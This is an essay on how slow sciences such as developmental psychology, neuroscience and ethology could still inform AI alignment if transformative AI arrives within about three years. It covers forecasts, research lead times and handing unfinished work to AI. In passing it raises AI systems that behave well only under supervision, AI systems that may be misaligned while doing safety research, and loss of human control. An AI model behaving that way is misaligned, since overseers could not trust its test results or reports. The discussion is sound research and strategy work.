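# Which slow empirical sciences can still matter for AI alignment if transformative AI is three years away

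## What would have to happen within three years?

Most AI alignment experiments run on computers, and researchers can often test an idea within days or weeks. Some older sciences study related questions in natural minds, but much more slowly. Neuroscientists might find out which brain circuits make people care about a stranger's pain, and whether engineers could build something similar into the signals that train an AI system. Developmental psychologists could help explain when children start keeping a rule that nobody is enforcing, which is close to what developers want from an AI system that no one is watching. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, especially under natural conditions, have long had to work out what an animal is after without being able to ask it, often while their own presence changes what it does. People who test AI models face a similar difficulty.

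These sciences gather much of their evidence over years or decades, but some forecasters expect transformative AI within about three years. Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and the route to it that matters most for alignment is the automation of research. If those forecasts are right, a study of childhood that begins now and reports in 2036 would come long after the decisions it could have informed.

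### How far the forecasts differ

To forecasters, a timeline is a probability distribution over when some level of AI will arrive. People usually quote only its median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. Someone with a three-year median therefore puts half the probability on later dates, some perhaps much later. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave September 2027 as their central date for the first "weakly general" AI system, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. Their central date for the first "general" system was November 2030. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who reviewed the best-known forecasts, has a much wider 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

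Median forecasts also move. In December 2024 Nikola Jurkovic, who had run workshops on planning for an early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, with a median at the end of 2027. He defined AGI as a system able to perform 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. In February 2026 he moved the median to the end of 2029, after his predictions for 2025 had proved a little too high and AI progress had affected the world less than he expected. In November 2026 he moved it back to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. Both revisions came within nine months, in which time a two-year study might not have finished collecting data.

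The main cause of the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, one of the leading developers, had given it unusual access. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase.

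Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of AI progress requires a far larger speed-up in researchers' own work. A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that computing. If faster research improves only the efficiency, efficiency must grow more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times. Finding those improvements takes both labour and computing for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and computing is unchanged, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in results, or roughly four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises the speed-up needed today to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, estimated their own speed-up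 at about twelve times.

Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and the evidence behind it is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted a majority of the material METR found most informative, and much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Still, it was enough to change the forecasts of people who already expected AI early. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, say they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. This is a demanding version of an automated AI researcher, a system that can do the work of the human researchers at an AI company. They also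 give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave a probability under 4% to the AI-driven acceleration they now infer from METR's figures. That is a reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to doubt the model, and they say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it went wrong.

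Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reads the same evidence more cautiously. He puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, none had appeared by the end of 2028. Wiblin was also cautious in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, which predates METR's assessment. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as it can with code. But coding is only one part of AI research, and Wiblin thinks the messier parts could lag by many years.

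The largest gap is between all of these and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. Its median year for AGI is 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the institute asked panelists between April 20 and May 11, 2026 how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year that would happen if it did. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

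The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen at all. Assuming it does, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, which are approximate because the medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. Superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events, gave a slightly earlier median of 2047, also assuming it happens.

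A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even if LEAP's date of 2050 for AGI is right. The researcher would be a private system that does only one kind of work, whereas LEAP's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and good at nearly every desk job, in the judgment of most of a panel. But Jurkovic expects AI to meet almost every definition of AGI soon after it automates AI research, and Mowshowitz also expects the rest to follow quickly. Anyone who accepts both dates has to reject that expectation. So the disagreement is partly about when automated research arrives and partly about how much follows from it.

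The panel answered six months before METR's assessment, and recent experience suggests that its forecasts tend to be too slow. In the same survey, experts expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to manage 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. One model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. An 18-month record of mostly short-range forecasts is weak evidence for a claim about 2050, but it makes the LEAP median hard to use as a reason to carry on as usual.

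Three years from December 2026 is December 2029. That is later than the dates Jurkovic and the AI Futures Project now favour, and ten years before the LEAP experts' lower quartile. A scientist who plans around it is using a short timeline, though not the shortest of these forecasts.

### Three deadlines

"Three years away" doesn't specify which event the research has to precede. Mowshowitz lists six events people may be timing, from the first system with a particular capability to human extinction. For a slow science, the important questions are who could still use a result and what they could do with it.

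The earliest deadline comes when developers settle the design of the systems that matter, which are probably the first automated AI researchers, since they will help build whatever comes next. Jurkovic argued in 2024 that the main reason to do safety research before automation is to control these early systems. Their design includes the training data, the signals that reward or discourage behaviour, and the tests a model has to pass before release. A result can affect these only if an engineer can try it within one development cycle. Engineers could do that with a dataset for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data), a new behavioural test, or a worked-out proposal for a reward signal. They couldn't do it with a finding that children learn fairness partly through play until somebody turned it into one of those. Developers revisit the design with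 each new model, so a team that misses one may be in time for the next, until AI systems do most of the designing. If an automated researcher arrives in late 2027, developers will settle much of its design some months before that.

The next deadline is the point at which AI takes over most research. In Jurkovic's original scenario, this takes about two years, with AI doing most of the work from 2027 and humans unable to add anything technical by the end of 2028. From then on, leaving an analysis half-finished loses little, because AI systems can complete it. A handoff is the passing of unfinished research, data or questions to AI systems that can continue the work. Jurkovic advised doing only what has to be done beforehand, because "AGI can do the rest." That seems right for analysis and theory, but it fails for observations that nobody made. No AI system can go back and record the first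 five years of a child who is now ten, and it is unclear how far simulation could fill the gap. Well-documented raw material, such as recordings, preserved tissue and long-running studies with consent for reuse, therefore keeps its value after this deadline, as do precise statements of what remains unknown.

Wiblin's point about feedback also suggests that AI might take over AI research well before it can run a field station or a nursery study, where results can't be checked automatically and may take years. Human scientists in these fields could therefore still have useful work after human researchers at AI companies have none left.

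The last deadline is what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Until then, a result can matter without being used in any training run, because it can influence people's decisions. Suppose ethologists showed that an animal's good behaviour under close supervision predicts very little about how it behaves unsupervised. The parallel with AI would be loose, but a company or government might still demand better evidence before trusting a model that had behaved well in tests. Such a result has to be clear and credible to people outside the field, even if it isn't something an engineer can build.

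The last two deadlines may fall close together. Mowshowitz thinks it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity passes the point of no return in 2027. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute, finds a loss of control plausible within 6 to 12 months but stresses how uncertain the timing is. The AI Futures Project and *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) both call for slowing development, which would push all the dates back. Their early dates assume that nobody heeds this call. Slow research has more time if development does slow, and how to weigh the two scenarios is a separate problem.

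### From a question to its use

The lead time of a piece of research, from the decision to do it to the use of its result, has to fit within three years. In that time, a team has to get funding and then instruments, collect and analyse observations, and publish its findings, and an AI developer has to adopt them.

A longitudinal study measures the same people or animals repeatedly over time. A team using one to learn how children come to keep rules when alone might need a year to win a grant, six months to prepare its recording equipment and recruit families, eighteen months to observe the children, six months to analyze the data and another six to get through peer review. These figures are illustrative, but none is unreasonably long. The paper would appear after four years, and AI developers would still need to read it.

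Either of two changes would make the same question feasible. If somebody has already made suitable recordings, the team can start at the analysis and publish within a year. If the team plans a handoff instead, it has to complete only the steps up to collection before AI takes over the research. Those steps take three years in this example, which leaves no margin. Money might shorten the wait for a grant, but it cannot make the children grow faster. The time they need to grow is incompressible time, the part of the lead time that neither money nor computing can shorten.

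Adoption is the step scientists control least. In a 2024 post, Jurkovic predicts that AI companies will use only a small part of outside safety research, and he advises outside researchers to multiply a project's importance by the probability that a company will put it into practice. To estimate that probability, he suggests asking whether the company's staff would share the work on their internal chat.

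Neuroscientists and ethologists may be unlikely to have their results used before the first deadline, however good the work is, because outsiders cannot easily see which design questions are still open inside a company. Even METR, with its special access, could not publish most of its best evidence, because Anthropic wanted to withhold information that might speed up its competitors. A laboratory that wants to meet the deadline would do well to find someone inside a developer who can say what form the results should take before it collects any data.

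## Why are these sciences slow, and which delays can be shortened?

In the imagined four-year study of rule-keeping, researchers spent only eighteen months watching children. The other delays have different causes and remedies. Lead time depends on biological time, throughput and institutional time. Biological time is the time living things need to grow, learn or reproduce. Throughput is the rate at which a team can make and process observations, which depends on its instruments, staff and supply of subjects. Institutional time is the time spent on grants, ethics review, publication and adoption.

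### Biological time

The Dunedin study in New Zealand has followed a group of 1,037 babies born in 1972 and 1973 into middle age. In 2011, its researchers reported that children who had shown more self-control between the ages of three and eleven were, on average, healthier and better off at 32, and less likely to have a criminal record. About 38 years passed between the births and the paper, and 32 of those were spent waiting for the participants to reach that age.

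Two American studies of brain development show how much the starting date matters. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study recruited nearly 12,000 children aged nine and ten between 2016 and 2018, and plans to follow them for ten years with repeated brain scans. Its last visits should fall around 2028, within a three-year horizon. The HEALthy Brain and Child Development (HBCD) study received its main funding in 2021, began enrolling pregnant women about two years later, and aims to follow roughly 7,000 children from before birth to about age ten. In December 2029 the oldest of them will be five or six. HBCD may therefore help in time with questions about toddlers, but questions about adolescence require data from ABCD or an older study.

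Animal studies can be just as slow. Jane Goodall began watching the chimpanzees of Gombe, in Tanzania, in July 1960. The records now cover 66 years, which is fewer than three chimpanzee generations of about 25 years each.

Researchers can't speed up growth, but they can sometimes choose a question that needs less of it, such as one they can study in a species that matures faster. A mouse is born after about three weeks and can breed six to eight weeks later. Even so, breeding a line that combines several genetic changes can take most of a year, and mice are poor subjects for questions about promises or rules.

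Another way to shorten the delay is an accelerated longitudinal design. A team recruits children aged three, four, five and six and follows each group for one year, which covers development from three to seven in one year instead of four. The team has to assume that today's three-year-olds will turn out much like today's six-year-olds, and it can't see whether a particular child who kept rules at three still keeps them at seven. That may not matter for a study of when a behaviour usually appears, but it means the design can't show whether an early disposition lasts.

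### Throughput

Money helps most here, because teams can often collect observations in parallel. ABCD recruited its full sample in about two years by using 21 sites. A single site recruiting at the average site's rate would have needed about forty years.

Some delays that look biological are partly due to how little observation is being done. Goodall saw chimpanzees fishing for termites with stems within her first few months at Gombe, but observers there did not record the first of a series of lethal attacks on a neighbouring community until 1974. That took longer because such attacks are rare, not because chimpanzees mature slowly. If the attacks are equally likely everywhere, people watching ten communities should see one about ten times sooner than people watching a single community. However, wild chimpanzees often need several years to get used to human observers. Extra staff or cameras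 at sites where the animals already tolerate people could produce results by 2029, but a new site probably could not.

Data processing also limits throughput. Coding behaviour from video by hand can take several hours for each hour recorded, and neuroscientists have similar backlogs in labelling cells and tracing neurons. AI already helps with this. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute, which studies the brain among other things, and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute are using agents built on Anthropic's model Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination, which can make projects take years. But the report is based on an announcement of partnerships and doesn't include a measurement of the time saved.

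### Institutional time

The best measurements of institutional delay come from medicine. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on the time health research takes to reach patients. One of those papers timed each stage of AIDS trials from 1986 to 1996. The median trial took 2.6 years from registration to completion. Researchers then took 1.4 years to submit a paper, and journals took another 0.8 years to publish it. Other scientists therefore waited about two years for results the researchers already had, which is most of a three-year horizon.

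Null and negative results take even longer to publish. Another review found that clinical trials with these results came out after six to eight years, compared with four to five for trials with positive results. For AI developers, a null result may be the useful one, such as a finding that children's obedience to an adult in the room does not predict what they do alone.

Most of these delays come from decisions that people could change. A funder can decide in weeks. A team can add a question to a running study, which usually requires only an amendment to its ethics approval. It can also post its paper and data publicly while the journal reviews them. Morris and colleagues warn against treating every lag as waste, since some keep people safe. Ethics review for research on children is one example, but committees could shorten the wait by meeting more often, without reviewing studies less carefully.

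How quickly people adopt new work depends partly on how scientists present it. One of the reviewed studies found that a paper introducing a new statistical technique to medical researchers took four to six years to collect 25 citations. In the same period, an article explaining a technique could collect 500. Citations are a crude measure of use, but the gap suggests that scientists in slow fields should write up useful work for AI developers rather than wait for them to find it in a specialist journal.

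### Where the "17 years" comes from

Three studies arrived at the often-quoted figure of 17 years for research to reach medical practice, but each measured something different. Balas and Bohen added up estimates for successive stages, from original research to use in the clinic. Grant and colleagues started from five advances in the care of newborns and traced citations back through four generations of papers. Those generations spanned 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. Wratschko gave a range of 10 to 17 years for getting a drug from discovery to market.

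Morris and colleagues found the agreement surprising and suggest that it may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring longer lags, since citation indexes and people's memories cover a limited period. The 17-year figure reached by adding up stages is also uncertain, because one component was itself a range of 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

Individual lags vary far more than the average suggests. The time from publication to a clinical guideline averaged about 13 years in British cardiovascular research and 9 in mental health. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks became a standard recommendation six years after a review of the evidence supported them. Doctors gave another drug, lidocaine, as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it worked. At the extreme, one study traced the electrocardiogram back 306 years. *How long does biomedical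 research take?*, a follow-up from 2015, adds that researchers had paid little attention to where in the process the delays fall, which anyone trying to shorten them needs to know.

The medical figure transfers poorly to AI. Much of the lag in medicine consists of clinical trials and drug approval, and a developer who wants to try a new fine-tuning dataset needs neither, which would make the lag shorter. But medicine also has guidelines, specialist societies and whole professions that carry findings into practice, and nobody has built anything similar between ethology and AI companies. Several of the studies also worked backwards from successes, so they left out research that nobody ever used. A chimpanzee study with no reader inside an AI company may never be used there.

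### What the incompressible share does to a project

A simple formula shows how much the incompressible part matters. Call the project's original length 1, and let *s* be the share of it that nothing can shorten. If everything else goes *k* times faster, the rest shrinks from 1 − *s* to (1 − *s*)/*k*, and so:

total speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. If a ten-year project has an *s* of 0.2, and the work that can be sped up goes ten times faster, two years stay as they are and the other eight shrink to 0.8, for a total of 2.8 years. If *s* is 0.5, the total is 5.5 years. The table gives the new length, in years, for other values of *s*.

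| Speed-up of the rest (*k*) | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| No limit | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

If a fraction *s* of a project's time is incompressible and the rest goes *k* times faster, the total speed-up can't exceed 1/*s*, however large *k* becomes. A ten-year project can finish in three years only if less than 30% of its time is incompressible, or no more than about 22% if *k* is 10. For the Dunedin finding on self-control, *s* was about 0.84, so doing everything else ten times faster would have shortened the time to publication from 38 years to about 33.

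The formula uses a single *k*, but AI speeds up some stages of a project more than others. In the four-year study of rule-keeping, the compressible stages took 30 months: twelve for the grant, six for preparation, six for analysis and six for peer review. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster and nothing else changes, the 30 months become 24.6, so *k* is only about 1.2 and the study still takes more than three and a half years. If the team has no AI, but the funder decides in one month and the team posts the paper publicly before peer review, the whole study takes 31 months. With both changes, it takes just under 26. The figures are invented, but they suggest that a team whose analysis is already fast should try to shorten a slow funding decision.

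The formula also assumes that the stages run one after another and that *s* is fixed. Teams can save a little time by analysing early recordings while they collect later ones, and much more by avoiding a second round of observation, because each round adds its own biological time.

### How much AI changes the rest

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former neuroscientist, gives an optimistic estimate that allows for five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. The first includes what this section calls biological time. Cells and animals "run at a fixed speed", he writes, and scientists often have to do experiments in sequence because each depends on the last.

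Even so, he guesses that powerful AI could speed up major discoveries in biology and neuroscience at least tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He mostly means broad tools, such as gene editing and new kinds of microscopy. He argues that these depend more on ingenuity than on long experiments, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, since too many animal experiments and instrument designs would have to work the first time.

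The guess of a tenfold speedup has two limitations for a three-year plan. First, the speedup starts only once powerful AI exists, and by then developers may already have settled the design of the first automated AI researchers. Second, the argument from ingenuity applies much better to tools than to cohort studies. Gene editing could have come earlier if someone had thought of it sooner, but the Dunedin researchers had to wait for their participants to turn 32.

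A sufficiently capable AI might avoid some of the waiting, for instance by replacing animals with cell cultures or simulations. Amodei expects some of this in the long run. But scientists would have to check a simulated childhood against real ones before trusting it, and at least the first check would have to use records of children who had grown up.

The best measurement of how well AI chooses experiments comes from AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. They proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could last up to 120 hours and use one high-end chip for up to 40 of them. The score compares how much computing a model and the best expert on each problem needed to reach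 the same result.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts at reaching a good answer (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that a computer could score reliably, usually in under ten minutes, so a model could see that an idea had failed and try another the same morning. In a laboratory or nursery, a team whose observations take eighteen months gets two attempts before December 2029. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, though with so few problems that could be chance. Hidden scoring is closer to normal conditions in ethology,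 where nobody gives researchers the correct answer at the end.

The strongest human experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its results varied, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness in the models would matter more with living subjects, because children and animals vary a great deal from day to day. A researcher who rarely repeated experiments on them would probably mistake a lot of noise for findings.

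Good experimental judgment is probably also worth more in slow sciences than in fast ones. A better design that makes a second study unnecessary saves eighteen months of waiting in a slow science, but only an hour of computing in a fast one. TasteVal offers no direct evidence on whether current models could produce such designs for slow sciences, because every experiment in it ran on a single chip.

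Laboratory work on molecules falls in between. Singh, Lane and colleagues, in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, connected AI models to laboratory robots that build and test new versions of an enzyme. According to a summary by CABBI (2025), a US bioenergy research centre, the system completed four rounds in four weeks, tested fewer than 500 versions of each of two enzymes, and made one of them 26 times as active. It needed only a starting sequence and a measurable property to improve. Claude has also designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* says this has usually taken engineers months per target, and that Claude worked in 48-hour sessions. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that life-science results are costlier and more complicated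 to verify than mathematical ones.

Both cases suggest a large *k* for design and a moderate one for tests that robots can repeat. A robot can test an enzyme in a week because it doesn't have to wait for an organism to mature. Design work can't remove the delays from cell cultures and animal experiments, which according to Amodei can add days or weeks to each round for cell cultures and months for animals.

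### Fast results from old data

AI can help most where someone has already made the observations. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had set Claude to search existing databases containing 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA (*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*).

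*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions. The agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. One agent found the new system outside the main search. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, it noticed a long run of evenly spaced repeats resembling those in CRISPR. Before reporting the find, it worked out how many repeats there were, checked them against systems already described and looked for earlier papers on them.

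Old data also helped with the follow-up. Published measurements from one virus showed that RNA copied from the repeats made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But nobody yet knows what the system does, and the researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active. Finding out requires laboratory work, which is slower than analyzing existing data.

Anthropic and Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who studied these systems for a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, disagree about how much of the discovery belongs to the AI. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says its scientists gave only high-level direction. Rodríguez Mestre says his team's unpublished work contains "essentially the same finding". He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found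 it first?* (2026). He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking them. He thinks it more plausible that human knowledge and direction shaped the search more than the company suggests. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't see them. Outsiders can't settle the question while the Copenhagen work remains unpublished.

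If Mestre is right, the 21.5-hour figure understates the work behind the result, because it leaves out whatever people already knew when they framed the search. The case for using archives holds either way, because both groups worked from sequences that other scientists had spent decades collecting and making searchable by computer.

Few records of children or wild animals are in well-organized databases, and AI agents can struggle to retrieve data accurately even from those. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several agents to retrieve sequences from a large public collection of virus data, and even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave them a purpose-built retrieval tool. A field station's decades of handwritten notes need more work. Someone has to scan the pages, match the names to individual animals and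 work out what each observer's abbreviations meant, and some of the people who could explain them have retired.

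## When is slow research worth starting if it may not finish?

A ten-year study could still have some value if transformative AI arrives in three years, because AI systems might finish the analysis. The forecasts might also be wrong, in which case the researchers would get their full ten years. But AI may soon be able to do the whole study for a fraction of the price, and the researchers could spend those years on more urgent work. Whether to start depends a good deal on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for biological processes.

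### Leaving work for AI to continue

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that research can deserve priority even if humans alone would need decades to make it practical. His main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for something to pursue goals and make decisions. He expects AI systems to take over alignment research at some point, with people directing them at least in the early stages. How well people can direct them depends on how well somebody already understands the problem. A partial result therefore helps before it has an application, because it gives people another direction to choose or a clearer description of an old one. Without such work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to pursue.

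Even someone certain that AI will arrive in 2028 can accept this argument, but its strength depends on how much a partial result improves the instructions given to the AI. In 2029, a team might ask an AI system to find out how children come to keep rules when they are alone. A better-prepared team could also give it 400 hours of recordings, notes on when an adult was in the room, two explanations that both fit, and a description of the observation that would distinguish them. The system could start on that at once, and the team would have some way of judging the answer. One reply to Nesov similarly argues that the most valuable things to hand over are a way to verify an approach and evidence about whether it can work at all, which favours doing the hardest part first.

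Jurkovic, whose forecasts appear earlier, replied to Nesov that AI agents will pursue a line of research only if the leaders of AI companies choose it or defer to agents that choose it. Otherwise, he writes, "all the work will likely have been for nothing." He concludes that researchers who count on handing their work to AI agents should put much of their effort into building credibility and a widely accepted account of how the work would help. He also suggests postponing engineering-heavy projects until engineering takes little effort, but notes that those projects may produce the results that outsiders find easiest to appreciate.

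John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagreed with Jurkovic about who will decide. Several companies have models of similar strength, and outsiders can run their own research as long as one of them keeps selling access. Wentworth therefore thought scientists should learn to use AI researchers well and worry less about persuading executives. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies control most of the computing and would use it for their own research once AI could automate that. Outside work might speed up but still fall behind the development of more dangerous systems. Thane Ruthenis added that companies might stop selling their best models once those became too useful for cyberattacks, or more profitable to use in businesses of their own. If progress accelerates, a 90-day delay in access could also leave outsiders with models as far behind the companies' best as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

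For the slow sciences, both sides are probably right about different steps. Wentworth's advice works well for a group that wants to label behaviour in old video, since it may not need the most powerful model and can pay for a good one. But if the research produces a proposed training signal, someone at a developer has to want to try it, so Jurkovic's warning applies in full.

Charbel-Raphaël's reply is the most sceptical that such work justifies the time it takes. He accepts that half a paper on decision theory is better for a future AI researcher than nothing, but thinks short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. It also takes time away from testing current systems or working on policy. He doesn't explain how he arrived at the factor of ten, so it is best read as a measure of how strongly he holds the view. He also suspects motivated reasoning, since the argument lets people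 continue research they already enjoy. That suspicion doesn't refute Nesov's argument, but it is a good reason for a primatologist to ask someone outside primatology whether a new field season would help AI developers.

Charbel-Raphaël also worries that flawed groundwork could entrench bad ideas. Suppose a team labels every case of a child obeying a rule as "rule-keeping", whether or not an adult was watching. An AI system that inherited only the labels might produce a thousand analyses of obedience under supervision and call them analyses of conscience. Charbel-Raphaël would give future AI systems less guidance of higher quality, perhaps mostly about methods and verification. In observational fields, the obvious protection is to keep the original recordings with the labels, so that a later researcher can discard the labels. A mathematical agenda has no equivalent of those recordings. Recordings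 also depend on theory, because somebody chose where to point the camera, but they leave more room to recover from a mistake.

Handing unfinished research to AI systems also assumes that people can trust those systems. In another reply to Nesov, a commenter objects that the systems expected to help may themselves be misaligned, and that AI safety research is already behind. The problem is worst where nobody can easily check the work. A proof checker can reject a false theorem, but no comparable tool can reject a false account of why one chimpanzee attacked another. Human experts would have to check at least a sample of the AI's conclusions, and they can do this better if they have worked on the question themselves.

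The argument also seems weaker for very ambitious projects. Knight Lee asked Nesov whether it extends to ideas such as emulating a whole brain without scanning one, which might need so much superintelligence that the human head start would hardly matter. Nobody gave a general answer, but the value of a head start does seem to depend on how much of the work it completes, and for some projects three years of human work would complete almost none.

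### Work that gets cheaper if people wait

The wait calculation comes from thinking about interstellar travel. If engines keep improving, a ship that leaves in fifty years may overtake one that leaves today, so the early crew would have done better to wait. Research that relies on fast-improving tools can likewise be overtaken by a project that starts later.

Suppose an analysis would take a team four years at today's speed, AI doubles that speed every year, and the team can't change tools once it starts. If the team starts now, it finishes in four years. If it waits one year, the work takes two years and ends three years from now. If it waits two years, it also finishes three years from now, but with only one year of work. Waiting three years is too long, because the team then finishes three and a half years from now.

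More generally, let *W* be the length of the job in years at today's speed and *g* the continuous growth rate of that speed. A team that waits *t* years finishes after:

*t* + *W*e^(−*gt*)

This is smallest when *t* = ln(*gW*)/*g*. If *gW* is 1 or less, waiting never makes the project finish sooner. In the example, *g* is about 0.69, so *gW* is about 2.8 and the best wait is about a year and a half.

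A research team can upgrade its software during a project. If the same team starts today and upgrades continuously, it finishes in about 1.9 years, sooner than if it waited at all. Waiting two years would reduce the work from 1.9 years to one. That saving matters to a funder with many projects and few skilled people, but a funder who needs one particular answer as early as possible should not wait.

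For a growing child, *g* is zero. If a team waits two years before filming children from age three to age five, it gets its film two years later and saves nothing except on equipment. Many studies combine the two kinds of work, so it can be best by this calculation to film now and leave most of the coding until later.

*Which questions can't we punt?* (2026) makes the fullest case for punting questions, or leaving them for later. The essay is about AI strategy, the study of how society should handle the arrival of advanced AI, a field with more open questions than people to answer them. At some point AI will greatly expand the capacity to answer them. Work done today could then be worth orders of magnitude less, unless somebody uses it before that point or it improves the AI help itself. So researchers should concentrate on decisions that people have to make before then. The essay puts the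 cut-off a month or two after strategic research capacity reaches 100 times today's level. It guesses that this is five years away, with a range of about 1.5 to 15 years.

The default is to postpone questions about later stages, such as how to divide up galaxies or design laws for living alongside superintelligence, unless someone can show why working on one now is timely. Questions still worth working on now include whether misaligned AI could be dangerous before superintelligence, and which early choices people will find hard to reverse. Even for a postponed question, a rough answer that takes little effort is often worth having in case postponing it was a mistake. Some theory may require so much sequential work that people have to start early. New concepts may also be worth developing now, because AI might be able to do research within an existing framework before it can invent a better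 one.

Ord accepts the logic but would discount late-stage work rather than exclude it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, in time for the answer to matter, and a 50% chance that it will do no appreciable extra work. Work done today then keeps its full value in half the cases and less than 1% in the other half, so its expected value falls by about half. If the chance of that much AI work is 90%, the expected value falls by a factor of about ten. But one project is often more than twice as good as the best project in another category, so a 50% discount shouldn't always change the choice.

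Ord then applies this to a whole field. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of total effort on a question adds the same value, so the value of one more hour is inversely proportional to the hours already spent. If AI has a 50% chance of making the human work redundant, people should do half as much of it as they otherwise would, and if the chance is 90%, a tenth as much. Both are much more than a token effort. Ord notes that the result may be affected by assuming that AI help is either overwhelming or absent, and that it isn't clear how best to relax this assumption.

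One of the essay's writers agreed with the mathematics but doubted that a 90% chance is hard to reach. For example, before the industrial revolution, people could reasonably have predicted that humanity would be far better able to think about space strategy by the time anybody went to the Moon. Ord replied that there are too many ways for AI help not to come in time. Outsiders may not have access to the tools, people may need the analysis early because ideas take time to spread, or AI may become excellent at engineering well before it is good at conceptual work. They agreed that a researcher who works on a postponable question should design the project for the case in which AI help does not come in time.

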